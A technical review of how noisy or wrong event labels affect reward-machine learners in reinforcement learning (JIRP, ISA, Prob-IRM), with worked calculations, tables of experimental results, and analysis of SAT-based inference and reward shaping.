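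Keeping the timing does not rule out all contradictions. Suppose the agent moves down, up, down and down again, which also takes it to the office in four moves. If the coffee detector fires falsely on the first move, the labels are ⟨{coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩, the same as in the genuine delivery, but the reward is 0. An agent that often acts at random will sometimes make detours like this.

Compression also removes some errors. If the coffee detector fires falsely shortly before or after a real visit to the coffee machine, with no other event in between, the two coffee labels merge into one and the trace is correct again.

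### How many episodes contain a false firing

If errors are independent from step to step, the probability that an episode of n steps contains at least one false coffee firing is approximately

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

where e is the per-step error rate. (The formula slightly overstates the figure, because a false firing cannot occur on the few steps that the agent spends at a coffee machine.) The table applies it to the coffee error rates calculated earlier for posterior confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

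| Episode length | Error rate 0.21% | 0.47% | 1.85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 4% | 9% | 31% |
| 100 steps | 19% | 38% | 85% |
| 500 steps | 65% | 90% | over 99.9% |

An untrained agent that wandered until the 500-step limit of the Coffee task would record a false coffee event in about two episodes out of three, even with a detector that is right 99.8% of the time. Missed events are much rarer. If the agent visits a coffee machine once per episode, a detector with the lowest error rate misses that visit in only one episode out of 478.

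A false coffee firing does harm only when the agent reaches the office after it and before collecting its first real coffee. If the agent already has coffee, the correct machine stays in u₁. If the agent never reaches the office, or collects real coffee first, the machine still ends in the right kind of state. The share of harmful episodes is therefore lower than the table suggests.

False decoration firings have no such restriction. At a posterior confidence of 0.9, the decoration detector's error rate was 0.65%, which produces at least one false firing in 96% of 500-step episodes. Each false firing would send the correct machine to u_R, unless the episode had already ended. In most experiments, however, Parac and colleagues added noise only to the detector for the first event the task requires, which is coffee here, so the decoration detector made no errors.

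### How the counterexample loop selects corrupted traces

The counterexample loop selects harmful episodes even if they are rare. JIRP and ISA store only counterexamples, and a correctly labelled trace is never a counterexample to the correct machine. So once the learner has found the correct machine, every further trace it stores is corrupted. This is true at any error rate above zero, and a better detector only delays the next corrupted trace.

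The agent's own policy helps to produce these traces. When the coffee detector fires falsely, the correct reward machine moves to u₁, and a well-trained agent heads for the office. Unless it crosses a coffee machine on the way, it arrives without coffee, but the reward machine still moves to u_A. Suppose the agent normally needs ten moves to reach the coffee machine. At an error rate of 0.21%, the detector fires falsely during those moves in about one episode out of 48. Over 200 such episodes, the chance of at least one false firing is above 98%.

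More experience does not reduce the effect of the error. The corrupted trace stays in the store permanently, and even a thousand correctly labelled deliveries add nothing to the store if the machine predicted them all. ISA's store for the Coffee task is so small that one corrupted trace would make up about a tenth of it, but one is enough to rule out a machine however many other traces there are.

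The convergence proofs for both learners rely on a rejected machine never returning. This prevents the learner from cycling through the same machines when labels are perfect, but once the store contains a corrupted trace, it also prevents the learner from ever going back to the correct one.

Parac and colleagues explain that their method does not relearn at every apparent counterexample because, with noisy labels, the learner cannot be certain that a trace really contradicts the machine. They add that trying to explain every trace would make the machine overfit to sensor errors.

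### A wrong label attached to one place

So far, each error has affected a single step of a single episode, but a detector can also mislabel a particular place every time the agent goes there. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, analysed this case for an extension of JIRP in which the agent keeps a probability for each proposition in each environment state. The label for a state contains every proposition with a probability of at least 0.5, so a wrong label appears on every visit until the agent revises its probabilities.

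They asked whether any machine can encode the reward on such labels, meaning that it outputs the right rewards for every path the agent could take. Their example is a grid with two rows and five columns:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | start | coffee | | | |
| **Row 2** | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. It wrongly labels the cell in row 1, column 4, directly above the office, as containing an obstacle. All its other labels are correct.

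The safe route runs along row 1 to column 4 and then down to the office. It earns the reward, but its labels now include an obstacle. A machine that rewards this route has to ignore the obstacle label. According to Verginis and colleagues, it would then also reward an agent that turns down immediately after the coffee and walks through both real obstacles, even though that route should earn nothing. They conclude that no machine encodes the reward.

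The paper's conclusion is right, but its two routes do not establish it for uncompressed labels, which its definitions use. The table gives the labels for both routes and for a third that completes the argument.

| Route after collecting coffee | Labels from the start | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, down (safe) | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 1 |
| Down, right, right (two real obstacles) | {}, {coffee}, {obstacle}, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |
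| Right, down, right (one real obstacle) | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |

The labels for the safe route and the route through two obstacles match only after compression. Before compression, they differ in the third label, so a machine could separate them. The route through one real obstacle has exactly the same labels as the safe route but earns no reward. No deterministic machine can give both of these routes the right reward, so the argument holds if this route replaces the one through two obstacles.

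The same paper claims that no reward machine exists for a larger example with wrong labels in four cells. This is correct under the extra assumption that the agent can stay in place, for instance by bumping into a wall. In the example, the office and the cell above it both carry the label {office}. If every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, it can reach one of these cells only after an odd number of moves and the other only after an even number, so a machine could tell them apart by counting moves.

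Some wrong labels do no damage. Verginis and colleagues change the task to "bring coffee or water to the office" and put water in the cell above the office. If the detector reports coffee there instead of water, a machine that requires coffee and then the office still gives the right reward on every path, because either drink satisfies the task. Verginis and colleagues say it is not straightforward to derive conditions for when such a machine exists.

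For fixed labels, however, it follows from the definitions that no machine exists if two paths have the same labels but different rewards. If no such pair exists, some finite machine does. It can track the set of all combinations of cell and task stage that are compatible with the labels so far. There are finitely many such sets, and the reward is the same whichever combination in the set is the actual one. This machine may be far larger than the true machine.

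Verginis and colleagues warn that when no suitable machine exists, their learner may build ever larger machines and take a very long time. They propose capping the number of states and stored episodes, with the last valid machine as a fallback. This stops the search, but the fallback machine may still be incorrect.

### Fixed errors and independent errors

Fixed and independent errors can have the same average rate but affect the learner very differently. OfficeWorld has 106 cells without a coffee machine. Suppose the detector falsely reports coffee in these cells at a rate of 0.21%. If errors are independent at each step, almost every long training run contains many false reports. If each cell is instead permanently right or wrong with the same probability, about 80% of grids have no wrong cells, and the agent never records a false coffee event. In the other 20%, it records one every time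 it enters an affected cell.

With fixed errors, the labels are wrong but still depend only on what happens in the environment. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof for JIRP requires a fixed labelling function and a machine that encodes the rewards on its labels, but the labels don't have to be correct. If some machine encodes the rewards on the wrong labels, as in the coffee-or-water task, the proof still holds with that machine in place of the true one. Under the theorem's other conditions, JIRP would still converge to an optimal policy, though it might learn a larger machine first.

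When label errors are independent, two episodes along the same path can produce different labels, and two paths with different rewards can produce the same labels. Each time the agent walks to the office without coffee, the trace has some chance of looking like a genuine delivery. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually produce such a trace with probability 1, and no reward machine will then fit every trace the agent has seen.

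Fixed errors can also be easier to correct. The agent in the work of Verginis and colleagues combines its sensor readings of each cell over many visits. When its beliefs have changed enough, it discards the stored traces, the machine and the q-values, and starts again with the new labels. Their convergence theorem assumes that the estimated labels match the true ones in every state after finitely many episodes, so it does not cover a learner whose labels stay wrong.

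This correction works only if the readings vary from visit to visit. If the detector always mistakes something in a cell for a coffee machine, each further visit makes the agent more confident in the wrong label.

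## Evidence from SAT-based learners

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs unmodified JIRP on wrong labels. Verginis and colleagues use the grid with the mislabelled cell to argue that it would fail. One of their experiments comes close to testing this by training a version of JIRP with limits on its search on labels that stay wrong throughout. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, ran JIRP on inconsistent data, but their labels were correct and their rewards were noisy.

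### How belief updates keep the formulas satisfiable

Verginis and colleagues' learner keeps two copies of its beliefs about each cell of the map. It takes labels from the working copy and updates the running copy with sensor readings at every step. After each episode, it compares the two copies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. If the divergence exceeds a small threshold, the running copy replaces the working copy, and the learner restarts from scratch.

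This arrangement protects the SAT search in two ways. Between restarts, a cell keeps the same label on every visit even when the sensor readings vary, so independent per-step errors never enter the stored sample X. The learner also empties X at each restart, so X never mixes traces labelled under different beliefs, which could contradict each other. Once the working copy is right everywhere, the true machine fits every trace stored since the last restart, so the search never has to try machines larger than the true one.

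The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, to a cell being a kitchen when it is not. A negative reading from a sensor that is right 90% of the time divides the odds by 9. The probability drops to 0.31, and the label is correct after one reading. If the sensor is right only 60% of the time, each negative reading divides the odds by 1.5, and the correction takes four negative readings in a row.

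In this model, the agent gets a reading for every cell at every step. If the sensor is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that most of 500 readings of a cell are wrong is about three in a million. Verginis and colleagues report that the estimated labels settled after about 500 steps in one of their tests, while the policy needed many thousands. A coffee detector that reports only on the agent's own cell would collect readings of each cell far more slowly.

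### The floor-plan experiments

The main experiments used floor plans from HouseExpo, a dataset of 35,126 house layouts. Verginis and colleagues turned the layouts into grids of cells labeled by room type, using five propositions: kitchen, bathroom, bedroom, office and indoor. In the first task, the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. An episode ended at the first non-zero reward or after 1,000 steps, and training ended after 500,000 steps. Verginis and colleagues limited the learner to four machine states and 20 stored traces, with the last valid machine as the fallback.

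Four of the five settings update the agent's beliefs, but they differ in where the agent gets the sensor accuracies it assumes. In two settings, the accuracies come from a neural network trained on 3,000 other layouts, and the agent draws them either at the start of every episode or once for the whole run. In the other two, they are random numbers, between 0.1 and 0.9 in one setting and between 0.4 and 0.5 in the other. The fifth setting starts with random beliefs and never updates them. This setting is the closest to JIRP on wrong labels, since it removes everything that Verginis and colleagues added except the caps.

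The preprint doesn't report the labels' initial error rate. If the random beliefs were uniform between 0 and 1, about half the entries would be wrong, and only one cell in 32 would have all five propositions right. Such labels would be far less accurate than those from a detector that errs on 0.2% of steps.

The table shows how many training steps passed before a given share of runs earned the full reward in test episodes.

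| Setting | A quarter of runs | Half of runs | Three quarters of runs | Mean belief replacements | Floor plans completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, redrawn each episode | 9,900 | 44,400 | 95,800 | 1.6 | 75 of 75 |
| Network, drawn once | 22,700 | 48,900 | 109,600 | 2.8 | 75 of 75 |
| Random, 0.1 to 0.9 | 11,200 | 40,100 | 103,000 | 3.7 | 75 of 75 |
| Random, 0.4 to 0.5 | 17,200 | 45,700 | 107,800 | 6.6 | 75 of 75 |
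| No updates | 35,000 | 189,900 | 500,000 (the limit) | – | 63 of 75 |

Without updates, half of the runs succeeded only after about four times as many steps. Even this flatters the setting, because Verginis and colleagues removed 12 floor plans on which the search for a machine took "unreasonably long". On 21 of the remaining 63, the agent did not converge to the optimal policy. Counting the removed plans as failures, the learner with fixed wrong labels succeeded on 42 of 75 floor plans, or 56%. (They report 290 runs for this setting, although five runs on each of 63 plans would make 315.)

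Wrong labels did not always prevent learning. On some plans, there may be a machine that gives the right rewards even when it reads the wrong labels, as in the coffee-or-water task, while on others the fallback machine may have been good enough. The published results don't separate these cases.

The second, harder task was to go to the kitchen while avoiding the bathroom, then to the bathroom while avoiding the bedroom. Verginis and colleagues tried it on seven floor plans. Without belief updates, training never produced a machine. With updates, half of the runs succeeded within 122,200 to 146,700 steps, depending on the setting.

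The preprint reports neither running times in seconds nor the sizes of the learned machines, but the caps allow a rough estimate of how large the formulas could get. Twenty uncompressed traces of 1,000 labels have up to 20,000 prefixes. With four machine states, JIRP's encoding then needs up to 80,000 variables to record the machine's state after each prefix, and up to 320,000 movement constraints. The learner abandoned any search that went past four states, so the delay on the 12 removed plans probably came from long traces and repeated searches rather than large machines. Verginis and colleagues ran everything on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

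### OfficeWorld and a crafting task

A longer version of the preprint adds an OfficeWorld task (coffee, then mail, then the office, while avoiding an obstacle) and a five-stage crafting task. Verginis and colleagues later published the work in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

In OfficeWorld, Verginis and colleagues compared a sensor that is always right with one that is always wrong, and told the agent which one it had. With either sensor, half of the ten runs had succeeded after 776,000 steps. An agent that knows its sensor is always wrong can reverse every reading, so it loses no information. With random accuracies, which the agent also knew, the figures were 818,300 and 737,600 steps. In the crafting task, the four figures ranged from about 1.2 to 1.8 million steps. They leave to future work the case where the agent is wrong about its sensor's accuracy.

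These runs show that correcting the labels early is enough for the learner to succeed. They provide little evidence about how it performs when errors persist, because its labels soon became correct. They also don't include the capped JIRP without belief updates. The two baselines are ordinary Q-learning, which receives only the current label, and a deep Q-network, which receives the last 200. Neither infers a reward machine, and both use fixed random beliefs.

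Both baselines failed, but Verginis and colleagues did not run them with correct labels, so wrong labels may not be the cause. Corazza and colleagues gave a similar network the last 200 labels, all correct, and it still did much worse than their reward machine learner on two tasks with noisy rewards.

### JIRP with noisy rewards

Corazza and colleagues published a short version of their study at AAAI in 2022 and a longer one in October 2025. Two of them, Gavran and Neider, had worked on JIRP with Xu and colleagues, so the study's JIRP baseline comes from people who knew the method well.

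In their Mining task, the agent must pick up equipment, find gold or platinum, and take it to a marketplace without stepping on a trap. The reward for each delivery is a random number, between 0.8 and 1.2 for one ore and between 0.9 and 1.3 for the other. Every other reward is exactly 0. In the Harvest task, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The most rewarding sale gives between 1.6 and 2.4, and breaking the order brings a penalty between 0.8 and 1.2.

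JIRP timed out on both tasks. Corazza and colleagues explain that on Mining it "tries to infer larger and larger" reward machines. They ran each learner ten times on a 3 GHz computer with 1.5 TB of memory, so a shortage of memory is an unlikely cause. The results don't include the time limit or the size JIRP's reward machines had reached. Without noise in the rewards, JIRP did as well as the other learners on both tasks, so it is fairly clear that the noise caused the failure.

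The labels were correct throughout, so this experiment measures the effect of inconsistent data, not detector error. The inconsistency is also unusually severe. An ordinary reward machine predicts one exact reward for a delivery, and a new random reward almost never matches it, so nearly every successful delivery in Mining is a counterexample. In the Coffee task, by contrast, the rewards are still 0 or 1, and a false coffee detection contradicts the correct machine only in some episodes.

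Corazza and colleagues' own learner changes JIRP's consistency constraint. Where JIRP requires the machine's output to equal the observed reward r, their learner requires only

|o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε,

where o(p, ℓ) is the expected reward that the machine gives for label ℓ in state p, and ε is a known bound on the noise. A small machine can then fit all the stored traces, and the learner reached an optimal policy on both tasks.

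The same change would not help with wrong labels. In the Coffee task, an episode where the detector falsely reports coffee can have the same labels as a genuine delivery but a reward of 0 instead of 1. If ε is below 0.5, no single output is within ε of both rewards. If ε is 0.5, a one-state machine that always outputs 0.5 fits every possible trace, so the learner learns nothing about the task.

### Why failed searches use up the time

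Before iterative deepening moves on to k + 1 states, the solver has to show that no machine with k states fits. It can stop at the first assignment that works if φₖ is satisfiable, but has to rule out every assignment if φₖ is unsatisfiable, and the number of assignments grows very fast with k. With three different labels, there are k^(3k) ways to connect k states, which is 64 for two states, about 17 million for four and about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ for seven. Solvers can discard large groups of candidates at once, but no known method does this quickly on every formula.

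Renumbered copies of the same machine also make it harder to prove a formula unsatisfiable, because the solver must exclude every copy, whereas any one copy is enough to satisfy a formula. The constraints that Corazza and colleagues published for their extension of JIRP fix only the initial state and include no numbering rule like ISA's, so they allow such copies.

The Mining task shows how noise makes the learner search at larger k. Every delivery ends with the label {marketplace}, and a machine state can output only one reward on that label. So if the learner has stored n deliveries with n different payments, the machine must be in a different state before the last label of each one. It therefore needs at least n states, even though the noise-free task needs only five. If two deliveries with different payments have the same label sequence, no machine of any size fits them.

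To reject k = n − 1, the solver has to prove that at least two of the n traces must share a state when there are only n − 1 states. This is the pigeonhole principle, a classic difficulty for SAT solvers. Proving its plain form with the step-by-step reasoning that most solvers use requires a proof whose length grows exponentially with n. JIRP's formulas contain the same counting problem, but they also contain other variables, so this result does not strictly carry over to them.

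The case is different when two stored traces contradict each other directly, with the same labels, λ followed by ℓ, but different final rewards. The machine cannot be in any state after λ, because that state would have to output both rewards on ℓ. Every state has a transition on every label, so the machine cannot be in any state one label earlier either. Repeating this step leads back to the empty prefix, where the machine must be in u₀, so φₖ is unsatisfiable. This proof takes roughly k² steps per label, so a solver that finds it can reject φₖ quickly. But the learner then tries k + 1, where the same argument applies.

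Wrong labels can therefore make a learner run out of time either by creating a contradiction, which leads to an endless series of searches, or by requiring a larger machine, which takes a few very hard searches to find. A learner can add few spurious states before inference becomes too slow. Even with correct labels, Verginis and colleagues found that their own implementation took unreasonably long to infer machines with more than seven states.

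### Letting the solver leave some traces unexplained

A MaxSAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard constraint and as much of the total weight of the soft constraints as possible. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) uses MaxSAT instead of an exact SAT search to learn formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". The rules for a well-formed formula remain hard constraints, but classifying each trace correctly becomes a soft one. The learner increases the formula's size until it classifies at least a share 1 − κ of the traces correctly, where κ is the error rate the user will tolerate.

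In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) compared an exact learner with a MaxSAT learner. They generated 148 sets of traces from 12 known formulas, then made noisy copies by flipping the positive or negative labels of 5% of the traces. The MaxSAT learner had κ = 0.10, and both learners had a limit of 900 seconds. On the noisy sets, the MaxSAT learner was orders of magnitude faster, and it returned a formula in most cases where the exact learner timed out.

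This evidence is only supporting, because the learners inferred logical formulas rather than reward machines, and the noise affected the class of a trace, whereas detector errors affect its contents. But the comparison isolates the effect of requiring a learner to fit every trace. Gaglione and colleagues assume that no trace appears with both classes, so some formula always fits perfectly, though it may be huge. The exact learner timed out even though such a formula existed.

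Learning time can rise quickly with formula size. In a related experiment on a simulated robot, Gaglione and colleagues took 37 seconds to find a formula of size 2 that misclassified 19.3% of one set of 300 traces. Finding a formula of size 3 took 38 minutes, about 60 times as long, and reduced the error to 15.7%.

Moving JIRP to MaxSAT would take more than a change of solver. Verginis and colleagues already used RC2, a MaxSAT solver, but still required the machine to fit every stored trace. Choosing κ is difficult because the counterexample loop selects corrupted traces, so their share of X can rise well above the share of corrupted episodes, and eventually above any fixed κ. A tolerant learner would also need to store a fair sample of the traces that its machine predicts correctly.

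No test of a SAT-based reward machine learner under label noise seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) presents a new SAT-based method, but it infers the labelling function and the machine's transitions together from sequences of environment states, so it does not start from detector reports. Its constraints come from pairs of state sequences that must lead to different machine states. Parac and colleagues cite JIRP among the methods that relearn after a counterexample. They object to this trigger using the overfitting argument described earlier, but do not support the objection with a run of JIRP.

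## What the policy learns from a wrong machine

An agent can use a reward machine in three ways, and a wrong machine can distort the agent's behaviour through any of them. The machine's current state serves as the policy's memory of the episode so far. The machine may also supply reward, either for finishing the task or as shaping (extra reward for progress towards the goal). Finally, it may end an episode by entering u_A or u_R, even if the environment would have let the episode continue.

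The table compares JIRP, ISA and Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues' method for noisy labels. Prob-IRM can leave some traces unexplained, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Its agent tracks a probability for each machine state (a belief) instead of a single state. "Machine reward" is computed from the learned machine's transitions, while "environment reward" depends on what really happened.

| Learner | Memory | Reward in training | Can the machine end an episode? |
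|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | Current machine state | Environment reward for the current machine state, machine reward for the others | No |
| ISA | Current machine state | Machine reward, with shaping in some runs | No, wrongly entering u_A or u_R triggers relearning |
| Prob-IRM | Belief over machine states | Machine reward plus shaping | Yes, once the belief in u_A and u_R together reaches 0.5 |

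JIRP mixes the two kinds of reward because it builds on an algorithm called QRM, which ISA's Q-learning agent also builds on. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) describe how QRM uses each experience to update the q-values of every machine state, not just the current one. The environment returns only one reward per step, so the updates for the other states have to use machine reward.

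When an exact-consistency learner makes updates for the current machine state, it matters little whether it uses the machine's reward or the environment's. If the two disagree about an episode, that episode is a counterexample and the learner replaces the machine, so they can differ on the agent's actual path only until the next relearning. The learner has no such check on its updates for the other machine states.

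Prob-IRM drops this safeguard. After each episode, it computes an error, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. It relearns the machine only when the average error exceeds 0.6. If a machine gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.2 in a third of episodes and close to 1 in the rest, the average error is about 0.54, so the machine stays in use and keeps giving the wrong reward.

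### The detour through B

In the spurious machine described earlier, an agent that passes A while carrying coffee moves the machine from u₁ to u₂. In u₂, the agent earns nothing for reaching the office, and only B leads back to u₁.

Suppose the shortest route from the coffee machine to the office takes 6 moves and passes A. A route that avoids A takes 10 moves, and one that passes A and then visits B takes 14. The table gives each route's discounted value under three kinds of reward, assuming correct labels and a discount factor of 0.99, as in Prob-IRM.

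| Route after collecting coffee | Moves | Machine reward | Environment reward | Environment reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past A, straight to the office | 6 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| Round A to the office | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| Past A, then B, then the office | 14 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

The shortest route earns no reward from the machine, so the agent goes around A if it can and otherwise detours through B.

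With QRM, the agent can learn this without ever trying the shortest route. Whenever the agent completes a delivery that the machine accepts, QRM also updates the q-values for entering the office in u₂, where the machine gives no reward for it. The q-values for u₂ therefore come to favour B.

The detour also makes the spurious state harder to detect. The trace that would reveal the error is ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {office}⟩, but a policy trained on machine reward avoids producing it. The learner gets this trace only when a random action takes the agent from A to the office without visiting B.

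If the agent trains on environment reward alone and uses the machine only as memory, it gets a reward of 1 for a delivery in u₂ as well as in u₁, so it learns to go straight to the office from both. (This assumes that the machine stays fixed, since JIRP or ISA would treat the first delivery in u₂ as a counterexample.) The spurious state then only lengthens training, because the agent has 432 more q-values to learn (four actions in each of 108 cells).

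A machine with too few states does more damage as the policy's memory than as a source of reward. Suppose a missed coffee event has led the learner to a machine that accepts as soon as the agent reaches the office. It stays in u₀ until then, whether or not the agent has coffee. In the short episode from the start of the Coffee example, the agent moves left from its starting cell to get coffee, returns to that cell, and then moves down towards the office. Even with correct reward, a policy that always picks the action with the highest q-value cannot do this, because it would need two different actions for the same cell and machine state. The agent would have to find a route from the coffee to the office that avoids the starting cell.

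### Shaping can bring the detour back

Prob-IRM's shaping gives each machine state u a potential,

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, u_A),

where |U| is the number of states and d is the length of the shortest path to u_A. A move from u to u′ earns an extra γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). In the spurious machine, which has five states, Φ is 4 for u₁, 3 for u₂ and 5 for u_A. Passing A with coffee therefore costs the agent 0.99 × 3 − 4 = −1.03, which is more than it earns for the whole task.

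Parac and colleagues point out that shaping of this form preserves the set of optimal policies. They are optimal for the reward that the shaping is added to, so if that reward comes from a wrong machine, a policy that takes the detour remains optimal.

Even when added to environment reward, shaping can change which route is best. Over an episode of n moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). This total is the same for all routes only if the potential counts as zero when the episode ends. In Parac and colleagues' printed formula, u_A keeps its full potential. An agent that delivers coffee in u₂ ends with a potential of 3 instead of 5, which is why the last column of the table ranks the straight route last.

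### What the learning curves would reveal

The Prob-IRM experiments measure the undiscounted return per episode, excluding shaping. A curve of this return cannot show the detour through B, whichever reward it plots, because the detour earns 1 within the step limit, just as the straight route should. Counting the steps per delivery would show it.

Other failures would show up in environment reward but not in machine reward. In Prob-IRM, the machine reward at each step is the change in the belief in u_A minus the change in the belief in u_R. Summed over an episode, the intermediate beliefs cancel, so the return is the final belief in u_A minus the final belief in u_R, apart from a negligible starting value.

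In the Coffee task, with a posterior confidence of 0.8 and a perfect office detector, if the coffee detector fires once and the agent then reaches the office, the belief in u_A and the machine return both end at about 0.8. They do so whether the agent visited a coffee machine or the detector fired falsely. The environment return is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but a curve of machine reward would show both as equally successful.

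Parac and colleagues do not specify which reward their curves plot. In their printed algorithm, the only reward comes from the reward machine, and the environment returns just the next state and the outcome flags. But their plots also include Recurrent PPO, a neural network agent with no reward machine, so its return has to come from the environment. The curves are comparable only if they all use environment reward, so that is probably what the plots show. Their published code and raw data should show which reward they used.

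The question matters less for the noise-free experiments with JIRP and ISA, because their learners replace any machine whose predictions disagree with the environment.

### The cost of starting again

Like JIRP in its basic form and ISA's Q-learning agent, Prob-IRM discards the policy after relearning.

When a learner must fit every trace and the labels are noisy, a good policy may not last long. Even at the lowest error rate considered earlier, a false coffee detection sends a well-trained agent to the office without coffee in about one episode out of 48. If each episode takes 15 moves, the policy lasts only about 700 moves, whereas JIRP needed up to 150,000 steps to converge on its OfficeWorld tasks with perfect labels.

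Restarting also exposes the learner to more detector errors. A new policy acts almost at random, so its episodes are long and far more likely to contain a false coffee detection than a trained agent's short ones. Relearning after one corrupted trace therefore makes another corrupted trace more likely.

Prob-IRM restarts less often because it waits for a minimum number of episodes after each relearning and adopts a new machine only if it scores better than the old one on the stored examples. In the Coffee task, one round of relearning was enough at every noise level. Prob-IRM's first machine never leaves u₀ and gives no reward, so the agent has no task reward to learn from until that round is complete.

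### Following a correct machine with faulty detectors

Noisy labels can produce a wrong machine, but they can also make an agent lose track of its state in a correct one. Both problems contribute to the poor returns that Parac and colleagues measured when they trained ISA on noisy labels. They compared ISA, which learned its machine from those labels and tracked its state with them, to a control agent with a correct handcrafted machine. The control agent also tracked a belief over states instead of a single state, so the gap between the two agents does not isolate the effect of a wrong machine.

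Experiments that start with a correct machine isolate tracking errors. Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents in each of two small grid worlds, with handcrafted machines and correct labels, until every agent always succeeded. They then tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps, altering each step's label with a probability called the noise level. To alter a label, they usually swapped one event for a random one.

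In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then must find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, the starting room shows which symbol the agent must collect and sometimes in which room.

| Noise level | CookieWorld success | Steps to success | SymbolWorld success | Steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35.8 | 100% | 18.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 36.0 | 99.9% | 18.6 |
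| 10% | 84.2% | 37.2 | 99.3% | 19.1 |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41.4 | 96.6% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45.0 | 92.9% | 22.4 |

Most altered labels did no harm. At 1% noise, about 30% of CookieWorld episodes of typical length contain an altered label, but success fell by less than two percentage points. In SymbolWorld, about 17% contain one, and success fell by 0.1 percentage points.

The policies were fixed during these tests, so noise could affect behaviour only by corrupting the agent's memory. Every failure in SymbolWorld came from collecting the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti explain that if noise alters the first reading of the instruction, the machine can enter the branch for a different symbol. The agent then pursues that symbol even if every later label is correct. In CookieWorld, every failed episode ran out of time.

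### Two student theses on noisy labels

Nodari's master's thesis at the University of Brescia, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studies deliberate interference with labels. He argues that the reward machine only stores information about the episode, and that this information comes from the labelling function. An attacker who can alter labels can therefore control the agent's memory without changing the policy.

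He proposes "blinding attacks" on optimally trained agents, aimed at particular events or edges of the machine, and considers when to attack. He tests them in three environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Parac and colleagues, who include Nodari, cite the thesis as evidence that wrong labels make agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong objective. The success rates in the table above come from random noise, which seldom alters the one reading that matters, so a well-timed attack should do more damage per altered label. Both studies introduce errors from outside, so neither tests whether an agent would learn to trigger misfires itself.

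In *Reward Machines*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Erdelez added noise during training as well. He tested three algorithms, each with and without shaping, on OfficeWorld and a new grid, Mordor world. He used handcrafted machines, ten noise levels from 0 to 90%, and 60 runs of 100,000 steps. The noise level was the probability that a random event replaced the true one when the agent entered a cell with an event. Empty cells never produced a false firing, so this noise model leaves out the most common error in the Coffee task.

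In OfficeWorld, performance mostly declined gradually as noise increased. Performance was more sensitive to noise in the hardest Mordor task, where the agent has to collect a ring and a key, destroy the ring, free a companion and leave, all without meeting an orc. At 10% noise, every algorithm that had learned the task without noise lost much of its reward. The worst affected, a hierarchical agent with shaping, lost about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is optimal.

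Tracking errors alone probably don't explain a loss of that size. The random replacement can match the original event, so with six kinds of event, 10% noise causes a misreading on 8.3% of visits. An agent that knows the task perfectly would read all five required events correctly in about 65% of episodes. It could often recover from a misreading by stepping off the cell and back on. Only a false orc reading ends the episode at once, and this would happen in about 8% of episodes. Much of the loss probably came from training on corrupted rewards and machine states.

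One of the algorithms, CRM, updates every machine state after each step, as QRM does. A wrong label therefore affects many q-values at once, yet CRM performed best at almost all noise levels. The additional updates seem to have done more good than harm.

Erdelez's agents received all their reward from the machine, and his plots show that reward. If a misreading moves the machine to its final state, the episode counts as a success. On the hardest Mordor task, most algorithms scored about the same from 20% to 90% noise, but they may not have completed the task equally often.

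Both theses assume that the agent already has a machine, so they provide no evidence about learning one from noisy labels.

### When a learned machine beat the correct one

In one test on the Coffee task, Parac and colleagues added noise to the office and decoration detectors as well as the coffee detector. Prob-IRM then did better than the agent with the correct handcrafted machine, which they had included as an upper bound.

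They explain this by the third route, early termination. With noisy coffee and office detectors, each step has some probability of a false transition towards u_A, and this probability accumulates over the episode until the agent stops too early. It accumulates more slowly in the learned machine, so fewer episodes end by mistake.

In a rough calculation at a posterior confidence of 0.8, steps on which no detector fires add almost nothing to the belief in u_A, but a false coffee firing followed by a false office firing raises it to about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is enough to end the episode. With the error rates calculated earlier from the printed grid, this sequence would occur in about 48% of 500-step episodes if nothing else happened. The machine reward would also be about 0.64, the same as for a real delivery with one firing of each detector, so training on it would not teach the agent to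 avoid the mistake.

The decoration detector should cause even more false endings with the handcrafted machine. A single false firing puts the belief in u_R at about 0.8 and ends the episode immediately. At the calculated error rate of 1.45%, a false firing happens once every 69 steps on average. Parac and colleagues mention only false acceptance. Repeating the test without the handcrafted machine's decoration edges would show how much each kind of false ending contributed.

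The handcrafted machine is correct for a perfect labelling function, but the agent had to run it on noisy labels. A machine that differs from it can therefore work better in practice, so a mismatch does not by itself mean that the policy is worse. In the test with trained classifiers as detectors, however, the agent with the handcrafted machine did slightly better, though both agents fell short of optimal performance.

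## Whether agents exploit detector errors

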